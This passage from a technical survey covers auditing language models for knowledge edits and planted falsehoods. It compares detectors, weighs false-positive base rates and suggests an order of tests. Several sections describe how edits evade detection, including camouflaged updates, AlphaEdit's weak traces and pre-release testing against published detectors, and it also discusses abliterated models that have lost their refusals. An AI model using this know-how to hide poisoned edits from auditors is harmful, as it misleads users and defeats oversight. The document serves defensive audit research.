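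None of the MEMIT results above includes a false positive rate, because the benchmarks measure how well editors work and their questions concern edited facts. MEMIT-edited LLaMA-3 correctly answered 45% of the questions one step beyond the new object, so a wrong answer is evidence of an edit only if unedited models correctly answer more than 45% of comparable questions about learned facts.

Models are especially prone to contradict themselves about facts that changed shortly before they were trained. If a model was trained soon after Friedrich Merz became German chancellor, its training data would include far more text that treats Olaf Scholz as chancellor. The model might name Merz when asked directly but answer a question about the chancellor's party as if Scholz still held the office. Editing a model to name Merz could produce the same inconsistency, so this test cannot distinguish an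 edit from outdated training data.

Poorly chosen questions also cause false alarms. In *Benchmarking Knowledge Editing using Logical Rules*, Moteu Ngoli, Kouagou and colleagues (2026) generated questions from rules that a program had extracted from a database, such as the rule that spouses usually share a citizenship. After an edit that made the actress Valerie Hobson Australian, the benchmark counted "Australian" as the correct answer for her husband too, though a model could reasonably answer otherwise. They report a gap of up to 24% between direct and implied questions, but the edited models did badly on both. In one dataset, for example, GPT-2 medium edited with ROME answered 7.6% of direct questions and 3.6% of implied ones exactly right. An auditor should use only implications that are certain and should test models that can answer the direct question reliably.

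The auditor can remove one source of error by checking each step separately, for example by asking which country Rome is in before asking for the tower's country. If the model answers incorrectly, its answer about the tower is uninformative. The auditor can also estimate the false positive rate on the suspect model by asking the same questions about a hundred other landmarks. If edits are rare, nearly all of these facts are unedited, so the share that fail is close to the false positive rate for facts of this kind.

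Asking several implied questions about each fact makes the test much stronger. Suppose a model answers 70% of such questions correctly for unedited facts and 40% for edited ones, and the auditor asks five questions per fact and flags the fact if at most two answers are right. If errors are independent, the auditor will flag 68% of edited facts and 16% of unedited ones. With a single question per fact, flagging every wrong answer would catch 60% of edited facts and 30% of unedited ones.

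The content of the wrong answers may also help. After an edit to the tower's city, a model may still put the tower in France, on the Seine, and a short walk from the Champ de Mars. These errors are consistent with one another and with the old answer. A model that lacks reliable knowledge of an obscure building would be more likely to make unrelated errors. Benchmarks usually mark answers only as right or wrong, so testing this idea would mean recording which wrong answer the model gave.

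Facts implanted by training on synthetic documents can pass these tests, so consistency doesn't prove that a fact is original. An auditor could still use implied questions to check the facts that Toketive flags, but can't multiply the two tests' false positive rates to get a combined rate. A true fact that appeared only a few times in the training data may, because it is rare, fail on both unusual token splits and implied questions. Running both tests on rare but true facts in an unedited model would show how often that happens.

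## Edits that leave weaker traces

Many detectors rely on a flaw in the editing method. DEED works because edited answers are too confident, and implied questions work because an edit often doesn't carry over to related facts. Researchers who develop editing methods want to fix these flaws for reasons unrelated to detection, so a detector can stop working even if nobody is trying to evade it.

### Edits that do not dominate the weights

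AlphaEdit is the clearest example. To protect other knowledge, its projection matrix P confines the update to directions that ordinary keys hardly use. For a single fact, the update simplifies to

ΔW = r kᵀP / (1 + kᵀPk)

Suppose ordinary keys use only the first two of a layer's three inputs, so P keeps only the third. For the edited key k = (2, 1, 3), Pk is (0, 0, 3) and kᵀPk is 9, so ΔW is r multiplied by the row (0, 0, 0.3). The update adds 0.9r to the output for the edited key and nothing for an ordinary key such as (2, 1, 0).

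Youssef and colleagues trained EditScope on AlphaEdit edits and tested it on other AlphaEdit edits. It gave the right object for only 1.9% of edits in GPT2-XL and 2.8% in Llama 3, although it rarely failed on ROME edits in the same models. On relations absent from training, its accuracy was 0.3% in GPT2-XL and 0.1% in Llama 3. Its slightly higher accuracy on familiar relations may just reflect guesses at common objects.

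The edits were also much harder to reverse. Removing at most 15 pieces of the edited matrix's SVD reversed most ROME edits. For AlphaEdit, the best match with the original model's answers was 81% in GPT2-XL, after removing 475 pieces from each edited matrix, and 64% in Llama 3, after removing 2,162. The removed pieces made up about 30% of each matrix's total in GPT2-XL and more than half in Llama 3. An auditor looking for one oversized piece would probably find nothing. Counting distinct continuations would probably miss the edit too, because that method removes at most 15 pieces, so all 16 versions of the matrix would still contain most of the edit.

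Youssef and colleagues attribute these results to the projection, which they think makes the edit less pronounced and prevents overfitting to the new object. One of their measurements suggests that the projection isn't the whole explanation. When they wrote 1,000 facts into GPT2-XL in batches of 100, the best match rate was 81% for both MEMIT and AlphaEdit, but reaching it took 750 pieces for MEMIT, which uses no projection, and only 465 for AlphaEdit. Both editors spread their changes over several layers, which makes the change to each matrix smaller and may account for some of the difficulty.

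Measurements of confidence also complicate the explanation. Sun and colleagues used KSTER's method of ranking prompts by their fall in entropy on batches of 100 AlphaEdit edits from CounterFact. The true prompt ranked in the top 20 of 1,000 for 87% of subjects in Llama3-8B-Instruct, 96% in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and 100% in GPT-J. These figures were at most seven percentage points below those for MEMIT. The ranking would be unlikely to work this well unless AlphaEdit also made the model unusually certain of its new answers. A classifier like DEED, trained on AlphaEdit edits, might therefore detect edits that EditScope can't read.

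EditScope may fail for a different reason. Its single trained input can activate many edits only if the subjects' keys share a component, and AlphaEdit removes the directions that ordinary keys have in common. If the rest of each key is specific to its subject, the trained input won't activate edits to subjects outside the training set. Comparing the projected keys of many subjects would test this explanation.

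An auditor who has the original weights can still detect an AlphaEdit edit from the changed digest or the nonzero difference in weights, and KSTER finds nearly all the edited subjects. Without those weights, an auditor can still get the new answer by asking the model about the edited fact.

Unintended loss of traces matters as much as deliberate concealment because it takes no skill. Someone who plants a falsehood with AlphaEdit leaves a weaker trace just by choosing a more recent tool. If half the edits an auditor encountered in Llama 3 came from ROME and half from AlphaEdit, EditScope would recover about half of the new objects, and this share would fall as more people switched to AlphaEdit. The auditor also couldn't treat a weak trace as a sign of bad intent, since a developer who used AlphaEdit to correct an outdated fact would leave the same kind of trace.

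EditScope recovered between 89% and 99.7% of the new objects written by r-ROME, an improved version of ROME, so improving an editor doesn't always hide its edits. Detectors therefore need to be tested on each new editor, even one that differs only slightly from its predecessor.

### Updates that point to the wrong subjects

KSTER is useful to auditors, but it also threatens the privacy of people whose data a developer has edited out of a model. Sun and colleagues propose subspace camouflage, a defence that makes the update point partly towards unrelated subjects while keeping its effect on the edited ones. This defence would be equally useful to someone hiding a malicious edit.

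They tested the defence on Llama3-8B-Instruct by measuring where KSTER ranked the true subjects among candidates from 2,000 records. The MEMIT and AlphaEdit tests used batches of 100 edits, so the true subjects' mean rank would be about 50 if the ranking were perfect and about 1,000 if it were random. ROME made one edit at a time. The table shows the strongest camouflage that lowered the edit success rate by no more than three percentage points.

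| Editor and test set | Mean rank, ordinary edit | Mean rank, camouflaged edit | Successful edits, ordinary | Successful edits, camouflaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT, CounterFact | 51 | 394 | 95% | 96% |
| AlphaEdit, CounterFact | 51 | 399 | 94% | 100% |
| MEMIT, zsRE | 47 | 162 | 91% | 88% |
| AlphaEdit, zsRE | 47 | 163 | 90% | 89% |
| ROME, CounterFact | 1 | 17 | 100% | 100% |
| ROME, zsRE | 1 | 30 | 100% | 97% |

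KSTER's mean rank of 394 doesn't determine its recall. Its top 100 could contain as many as 82 of the 100 edited subjects if the other 18 were at the very bottom of the list, but its recall was probably much lower. On the same camouflaged MEMIT edits from CounterFact, Sun and colleagues' output-only method had a mean rank of 324, and its recall fell from 66% to 3%. On zsRE, its mean rank was 162, the same as KSTER's, and its recall fell from 69% to 38%.

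An auditor can recover some of the lost subjects by checking a longer list. With the mildest camouflage tested, MEMIT edits on CounterFact had a mean rank of 149. If 100 unrelated names took the first 100 places and the edited subjects took the next 100, the mean would be 150.5, so a list of 200 names may have included nearly all the edited subjects. The camouflaged MEMIT edits on zsRE in the table had a mean rank of 162, so at least half of the edited subjects must be in the first 325 places; otherwise the mean would be higher.

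Camouflage protects a single edit the least. It moved the subjects of ROME edits from first place in the list of suspects to 17th or 30th on average, and an auditor could check 30 names by hand. Each average comes from only five runs, and the ranks varied widely, so an auditor would need a longer list to find some subjects.

Sun and colleagues also prove that an auditor who examines only the SVD of ΔW can't tell whether someone has used the camouflage. The proof doesn't cover auditors who also run both models, and they could notice the damage the camouflage causes. For the unrelated subjects that KSTER now tends to rank highly, the share of true facts the model recalled fell from 51% to 36% with MEMIT and from 52% to 22% with AlphaEdit, at the CounterFact settings in the table. If an auditor asks both models about the names at the top of KSTER's list, many new errors about unrelated subjects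 would suggest that those names are decoys.

The auditor could also skip the step that camouflage disrupts and look directly for falls in entropy. The edited model should be unusually certain of the new answer, since the edit still works. Combining 2,000 candidate subjects with 1,000 prompts gives two million short inputs to run through each model, which is manageable computation. The auditor would have to test how often damaged facts about unrelated subjects cause similar falls in entropy.

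Camouflage doesn't hide that someone edited the model. The digest still changes, the same few matrices differ from the originals, and the rank of the difference still indicates roughly how many subjects the edits concern. Sun and colleagues suggest that policymakers consider making auditable edits a standard requirement. A developer who needs to keep deleted data private could, for example, give an auditor a confidential list of edits. The auditor could then repeat those edits on the original model and check whether they account for the whole difference.

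### Implanted facts that resemble learned ones

An auditor without the original weights can look for edited facts that don't behave like learned ones. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) tested how far this approach works by implanting 24 false facts, one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B. It used three methods: a persuasive system prompt (an instruction placed before the conversation), AlphaEdit, and fine-tuning on 40,000 synthetic documents mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

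Facts implanted with AlphaEdit were the easiest to expose, although its edits are among the hardest to find in the weights. The model often repeated one part of the false claim but failed to apply it elsewhere. Questions about the consequences of a fact can therefore reveal AlphaEdit edits that EditScope misses. The test may exaggerate this weakness, because an ordinary edit changes only one triple, while each false fact in the test was a description several paragraphs long that Slocum and colleagues had to break into many single-sentence edits.

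Synthetic documents produced much more consistent behaviour. A model trained to accept that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F applied this claim when writing code for a smart oven, answering questions about safety in commercial bakeries and estimating their maintenance budgets. The system prompt had similar effects on these indirect questions.

Slocum and colleagues challenged the models directly. They told each model that it had just been fine-tuned on something false and should answer from first principles, asked it to criticise a text containing the false claim, and had another model argue against the claim over four turns. The prompted models often gave up the claim, while the models trained on synthetic documents usually defended it, sometimes by citing supporting details from their training.

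In Qwen3-32B, with six facts implanted by the same kind of training, up to 1,200 tokens of reasoning also had almost no effect on how often the model gave the false answer. In one case, the model's reasoning mentioned that 350°F was common advice, but it still answered 450°F. An auditor therefore can't rely on asking the model to check its own answer.

The plausibility of the implanted facts made a large difference. The table shows results for facts implanted with synthetic documents, both under direct challenge and on the more demanding of two probes.

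| Type of false fact | Example | Survived challenges | Result of the adversarial probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS | Usually | Missed all |
| Event within the period of the training data | The golfer Dustin Johnson turned down LIV Golf | Usually | Missed three of five |
| Subtle technical falsehood | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane | Usually | Detected |
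| Obvious falsehood | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Less often | Detected |

A model's response to an obvious falsehood can depend on the form of the question. The model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. Asking for both a solution and a critique would reveal the contradiction.

The probes are simple classifiers that use a model's hidden states to tell true statements from false ones. Slocum and colleagues trained the standard probe on 200 general-knowledge questions and applied it to implanted facts. Except for the most obvious falsehoods, it usually labelled the implanted claim true and the original fact false, whether the claim was implanted through the system prompt or synthetic documents. An auditor relying on such a probe would therefore misjudge most of these claims.

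The adversarial probe also learned from implanted facts. Slocum and colleagues implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in the smaller Llama 3.1 8B and included 20 facts they had not implanted in the probe's data. They trained the probe on 59 of the 60 facts and tested it on the remaining one, repeating this for each fact. It identified most of the false facts, including those implanted by the other methods. The exceptions were the plausible facts from synthetic documents shown in the table.

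However, this probe detects falsehoods, whereas an auditor needs to detect edits. An implanted true fact is still an edit, but the adversarial probe learned to put such facts in the same class as original knowledge. When Slocum and colleagues removed the implanted true facts from the training set, the probe could also use signs of the implanting process. It then caught more of the false facts about events within the training period, but it still missed some of them and all of those about later events. An edit detector should go further and put implanted true facts in the edited class.

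The probe may also depend on the style of the synthetic documents, so it might not work for facts implanted with documents in a different style. It partly used features related to how normal a statement seems, and the synthetic documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web text does.

Tests that look for remnants of an earlier answer can't detect an edit about an event after the model's training data ended, because the model never had an earlier answer. Greater willingness to answer questions about such events may be a clue. The unedited model declined about half of these questions because they were too recent, whereas the fine-tuned models declined 20%. Legitimate further training on recent news would have a similar effect, so an auditor would still need to check the answers against a current source.

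Fine-tuning with synthetic documents still changes the digest and the weights. Comparing activations may be less useful, because adding ordinary web pages to the training data weakens the trace in activations. Slocum and colleagues added these pages to stop the model from mentioning the false fact in unrelated answers. The model still gives the false answer when asked the right question.

### Training detectors on harder edits

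A detector's published accuracy is usually measured on edits that weren't designed to evade it. An editor who wants to evade detection can run any published detector on the edited model before releasing it and discard any edit the detector flags. The auditor can respond by training a new detector on edits that are harder to detect.

In Slocum and colleagues' work, a standard probe accepted many implanted falsehoods as true, but an adversarial probe, trained on implanted examples, detected most of them. The experiments with the two probes used different models, so comparing them doesn't measure the improvement precisely. The adversarial probe also had labelled examples from the same model and implanting method. An auditor would have to create such examples by implanting facts in a related model.

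EditScope failed on AlphaEdit even after training on AlphaEdit edits. The edited weights may still contain usable information, since Youssef and colleagues trained only the layer before the edited matrices, and a different design might work better. DEED had a similar difficulty with MALMEN, whose edits left only a weak signal even when the classifier was trained on other MALMEN edits.

KSTER was not adapted to camouflage in the results above, and a modified version might do better. An auditor could make camouflaged edits to the original model and learn from them which patterns of damage usually accompany an edited subject. Sun and colleagues' proof rules out learning this from the SVD of the weight difference alone, so the modified detector would also need the two models' answers or hidden states.

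Evading one detector can make an edit easier to detect in another way. Camouflaging an edit damages facts about unrelated subjects, and making it hold across more token splits damages closely related facts. An auditor can therefore make evasion harder by using several detectors based on different signals, though each additional detector adds false alarms. Keeping one detector private would prevent an editor from testing against it, but outside researchers couldn't check its error rates.

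## Auditing a whole model for unknown edits

Researchers usually test detectors on sets in which half the facts are edited. An auditor who downloads a model and has no particular fact in mind might check 10,000 facts, only ten of them edited. Even a low false positive rate then produces many more false flags than true ones.

### Ten edits among 10,000 facts

When Baser and colleagues ran their token-split test on Llama 3 with CounterFact, it caught 87.2% of edits and wrongly flagged 15.2% of unedited facts. At those rates, the auditor would get about 9 true flags from the 10 edited facts and 1,518 false ones from the 9,990 unedited facts, so only about one flag in 175 would be right.

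DEED's best result in *Has this Fact been Edited?* is a precision of 98.6% and a recall of 97.4%, on ROME edits to GPT-J using the zsRE dataset. The false positive rate is about 1.4%. At these rates, an auditor checking 10,000 facts would get about 10 true flags and 138 false ones. The table gives the same calculation for other published rates.

| Detector and edits | Edits caught | False positive rate | True flags | False flags | Flags that are right |
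|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token splits chosen by similarity, CounterFact | 87.2% | 15.2% | 9 | 1,518 | 0.6% |
| Random token splits, CounterFact | 40.6% | 1.6% | 4 | 160 | 2.5% |
| DEED, ROME edits, zsRE | 97.4% | 1.4% | 10 | 138 | 6.6% |
| DEED, ROME edits, CounterFact | 90.2% | 8.7% | 9 | 869 | 1.0% |
| DEED, MEMIT edits, CounterFact | 76.7% | 20.4% | 8 | 2,037 | 0.4% |

The DEED rows overstate how well the classifiers would detect unknown edits, because each classifier was trained on the same editor and dataset it was tested on. In another experiment, the DEED researchers trained classifiers on edits from one dataset and tested them on edits from the other, made in a fine-tuned relative of the original model. F1 scores for ROME were between 83% and 91%. For MALMEN edits from CounterFact, they fell to 26% in GPT-J's relative and 7% in GPT2-XL's.

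When a detector flags a fact, the odds that the fact was edited increase by a factor equal to the detector's recall divided by its false positive rate. If 10 facts in 10,000 were edited, the odds start at 1 to 999. The token-split test multiplies them by about 6, and DEED's best classifier by about 70. That factor has to exceed 999 for a flag to be more likely right than wrong, so even a detector that catches every edit needs a false positive rate of about 0.1% or less. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.1%, a researcher would have to test about 3,000 unedited facts without a false flag, and DEED's best result is based on only 813.

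The auditor might still be able to tell from the number of flags that someone has edited the model. With DEED's best rates, ten edits would add about 10 flags to an expected 138, too few to distinguish from chance variation, which has a standard deviation of about 12. A thousand edits would add about 960 flags and be obvious. A hundred would add 96, also well above chance variation, but the auditor would have to know the false positive rate for this particular model and list of facts. If the true rate were one percentage point higher than assumed, that alone would add 100 flags.

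### Adding a second test

Suppose the auditor runs DEED first and then applies the token-split test only to the facts that DEED flags. If both tests kept the rates above on the same model and made independent errors, about 8.5 true flags (9.74 × 0.872) and 21 false ones (138 × 0.152) would remain. The auditor could check these roughly 30 facts by hand in an afternoon. DEED should go first because it needs much less computation per fact.

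Independence here means that an unedited fact that fails the first test is no more likely than other unedited facts to fail the second. Two tests of confidence would not be independent. If the auditor followed DEED with a threshold on next-token entropy, a well-known fact could fail both tests because the model answers it very confidently, and most of the 138 false flags might remain. Token splits and implied questions may also falsely flag some of the same facts.

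Combining DEED with the token-split test could leave fewer false flags than combining two independent tests with the same error rates. DEED's false flags probably include many facts that the model has learned very well, and its answers to those should stay the same under unusual token splits. If the token-split test also flagged only 5% of DEED's false flags, about 7 would remain, instead of the 21 expected from independent tests. This is a guess, because no published experiment appears to have run both tests on the same facts. An auditor could measure the overlap in a related model but would need thousands of unedited facts, because independent tests with these error rates would both flag only about 21 in 10,000.

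Adding a second signal helped detect a different kind of change. *Has This Checkpoint Been Abliterated?* (Hurtado, 2026) looked for abliterated models, which people have altered to stop them refusing harmful requests. One signal measures the gap between a model's activations on harmful and harmless prompts and compares it with the gap in a trusted reference model. The other is the share of each weight difference that lies in its largest rank-one component. The activation signal had an AUROC of 0.84, the weight signal 0.90 and their sum 0.95. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen altered model scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one.

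Hurtado also cites a correlation of −0.41 between the signals as a sign that they complement each other. However, abliteration lowers the activation signal and raises the weight signal, so we would expect a negative correlation across a mix of altered and harmless models if both signals worked. The correlation among harmless models alone would be more useful for predicting shared false alarms. The rise in AUROC is better evidence for combining the signals.

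### Finding an edit with random prompts

An auditor without a list of facts to check could send the model random prompts. If an edit changes one answer in a million, the probability that n independent prompts all miss it is (1 − 10⁻⁶)ⁿ, or approximately e^(−n/1,000,000). A 95% chance of producing at least one changed answer therefore requires about 3 million prompts (1,000,000 × ln 20). A benchmark of 10,000 questions gives about a 1% chance.

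The auditor also has to notice the changed answer. With a reference model, a program can run the same prompts through both models and list the disagreements. Without one, the auditor has to pick out the edit from the model's ordinary mistakes. If the model gets 1% of the prompts wrong, it will make 30,000 such mistakes.

The one-in-a-million rate is an assumption. An edit about an obscure person might affect one prompt in a billion, and the auditor would then need 3 billion prompts. Random prompts also often repeat popular subjects. The auditor could instead use the same 3 million prompts to ask 30 questions about each of 100,000 subjects, which would be certain to include the edited fact if its subject and relation were on the list. CounterFact, by comparison, has 20,391 subjects.

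Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, studied when an auditor can make up for limited access to a model with more queries or computation. Queries and computation mattered more than access for estimating how differently a classifier treats two groups. Access was decisive for detecting whether a developer had swapped a model's real response for its response to another input. Edit detection was not one of their three tasks, but it is probably closer to detecting swapped responses. An auditor with the original weights can detect an edit without sending a prompt, but if the edit is obscure enough, no feasible number of prompts can make up for not having those weights.

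Good benchmark scores are therefore weak evidence that a model is unedited. When Mao and colleagues used ROME to plant misinformation in Llama3-8B-Instruct, accuracy on each of two question-answering benchmarks fell by only 1.1 percentage points. In *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad*, Anand (2026) made 1,000 successive edits to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with a cautiously tuned form of LoRA, and the model's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, stayed the same to four decimal places.

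Anand did find a change in how the model handled facts that nobody had edited. Anand gave the model a passage that contradicted an answer it had memorized and measured how strongly it preferred one answer to the other. After a thousand edits, the spread of these preferences across facts was 36% smaller, and the model's error rate on its most confident quarter of decisions had risen from 22% to 34%. A test like this could reveal heavy editing without a prompt about any edited fact. However, the auditor would need the earlier model for comparison, and the experiment used far more edits than the ten in the example above.

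### Choosing facts worth testing

A well-chosen list of facts to check can improve an audit more than a better detector can. Suppose the auditor picks 200 facts that someone might profit from changing, such as a company's safety record, and the list happens to include five of the ten edits. DEED's best classifier would correctly flag about 5 facts and falsely flag about 3. Even the token-split test would correctly flag 4 and falsely flag only 30. Neither method would examine the five edits missing from the list.

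Popular facts are a sensible place to start because more people will encounter a falsehood about them. Such facts may also be easier to change. Mao and colleagues found that planted errors about common knowledge succeeded more often than errors about specialised subjects, and carried over better to related questions. But both kinds had high success rates, so specialised facts are worth checking too.

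An auditor looking only for falsehoods can first compare the model's answers with a reliable source, then test only the wrong ones for edits. If the model gets 2,000 of the 10,000 facts wrong, those 2,000 should include all ten planted falsehoods. Skipping the other 8,000 would remove four fifths of the false flags if the false positive rate stayed the same, but the rate might well rise because wrong answers may be more fragile.

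In some audits, the auditor already knows which facts to test. Baser and colleagues mention a regulator checking whether a developer has complied with a request to delete personal data. The regulator can take the list of facts from the request.

An auditor can also ask the model which facts were implanted, if this was done by fine-tuning on synthetic documents. Slocum and colleagues told models that they had recently been fine-tuned on some true or false information and asked them to identify it. The models did poorly in a single answer but better after a four-turn conversation with a second model, which hadn't been told the subject either. Asking whether the model had any "surprising beliefs" also worked well, because the training documents had tended to describe the false claims as surprising. Removing such wording from the documents could make this question ineffective. ROME and MEMIT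 edits don't use such documents, so there is little reason to expect the question to expose them.

### An order for the tests

The auditor should begin with the most conclusive test that their access allows. The table lists the tests from most access required to least, with the conclusion that each result supports.

| What the auditor has | First test | Conclusion if positive | Conclusion if negative |
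|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's signed digest | Recompute the digest | The files differ from the signed ones | These are the files the developer signed |
| The original weights | Subtract them and score candidate subjects | Someone changed these matrices, and the top subjects need checking | The weights match the original |
| A reference model to run | Give both models the same prompts | The models differ on these prompts | The models agree on the prompts tried |
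| The suspect's weights and a public relative | Train a classifier on edits planted in the relative | This fact resembles known edits | The listed facts don't resemble edits made by these editors |
| The suspect's weights alone | Try other token splits of each listed fact | This answer is unusually fragile | The listed answers are robust |
| Text answers alone | Ask questions that follow from each listed fact | The model contradicts itself | The listed facts are consistent |

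Only the first two tests can clear a whole model, and only relative to the version the auditor compares it with. The auditor should get that version from the developer, not from whoever uploaded the suspect model. Hurtado found that naming an already altered model as the reference hid the alteration from both signals. Choosing the wrong reference by honest mistake did less harm. When Hurtado compared an abliterated chat model with the base model it was trained from, the audit still detected the change, although the average share of the weight difference in its largest piece fell from 1.0 to 0.77.

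A negative result from any test is weak evidence until the auditor has shown that the test works on the model being audited. *The Mask Is Not the Model* (2026) gives an example from an audit of a different property, whether later tokens can influence a model's processing of earlier ones. Three Falcon-H1 models scored exactly zero at every layer, which looked like a perfect result. The researchers then planted 24 faults, and the scores were still zero because the models had not loaded into a state in which the audit could work.

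An auditor can test a detector by planting known edits in a copy of the suspect model. If the detector catches all 59 planted edits, the auditor can be 95% confident that it catches more than 95% of edits of that kind (0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05). This result applies only to the editing methods and types of fact that the auditor used.

### Edits, errors and malicious changes

A wrong answer can come from a false statement in the training data, poor recall, or an edit. Knowing the cause helps a developer decide where to look. *Has this Fact been Edited?* suggests that if a detector flags a factual error as an edit, developers should check the model for unauthorised changes before searching its training data.

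Correctly detecting an edit does not prove that the edited answer is false or that the person who made it had malicious intent, because developers make legitimate corrections with the same editing tools that an attacker would use. Even an edit that introduces a falsehood may be an honest mistake, such as an answer copied from an outdated database.

Edits that correct a model might be harder to detect than edits that insert falsehoods. After Mao and colleagues edited Llama3-8B-Instruct with ROME, the model correctly answered 46% of multi-step questions about real-world updates but only 21% of those about invented facts. An auditor who looks for contradictions would therefore find more among the invented facts. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the model may already have learned some of the real updates in training.

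Weight differences can sometimes reveal the purpose of a whole training run. *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates* (2026) introduces a method that subtracts a trusted base model's weights from those of a fine-tuned model and measures whether the difference more closely resembles those from harmful or harmless training. It achieved an AUROC of 0.991 in a matched comparison. A single factual edit provides much less evidence of purpose. An auditor may recover the edit's subject and new object, such as "Eiffel Tower" and "Rome", but these don't show why someone made the edit.

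Evidence of intent therefore has to come mostly from outside the weights. An auditor can ask the uploader for a list of edits and check whether the flagged facts are on it. Several undisclosed edits that all favour one company would be suspicious. So would an uploader name that imitates another developer's, as in the PoisonGPT demonstration.

### Audits of public models

In August 2026, Hugging Face hosted more than 395,000 open text-generation models, according to Baser and colleagues. No published audit appears to have searched these models for planted facts. The PoisonGPT edit became known because its creators announced it.

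Hurtado's study of abliteration is the closest to a real audit. Hurtado scored 57 public models that had lost their refusals and 37 with harmless changes, such as ordinary fine-tuning. When the threshold was set on some model families and tested on another, the audit caught 90% of the altered models and wrongly flagged 11% of the harmless ones. Hurtado recommends reviewing flagged models rather than rejecting them automatically. The base rate supports this advice. If one in every 1,000 of the 395,000 models contained a planted fact, a detector with the same rates would correctly flag about 356 models and wrongly flag about 43,400.

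Abliteration is also easier to find than a single edited fact, because it changes the model's response to a whole class of requests. A ROME edit would make a rank-one change to one matrix, which would give the strongest possible reading on Hurtado's weight signal for that matrix. But Hurtado averages the signal over many matrices, and if the unchanged matrices counted as zero, the average could be too low to flag.

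Published detection tests also lag behind the models people now download. The newest model tested for edits made by formula appears to be Tulu3.1 8B, from early 2025. The newest tested for facts implanted by fine-tuning is Qwen3, also from 2025. In their November 2026 work on recovering old answers, Baser and colleagues edited only GPT2-XL, GPT-J and Llama3 8B, and used a 2026 model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, only to grade answers.

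No published test appears to cover edits to an open model released in 2026, such as Gemma 4 or DeepSeek-V4. Differences in design between tested and newer models may matter as much as age. Many of the largest open models now replace each layer's single MLP with several smaller ones, called experts, and send each token to only a few of them. A fact may then be spread over several output matrices, and an auditor would have to work out which to examine before applying any method that starts from one edited matrix.
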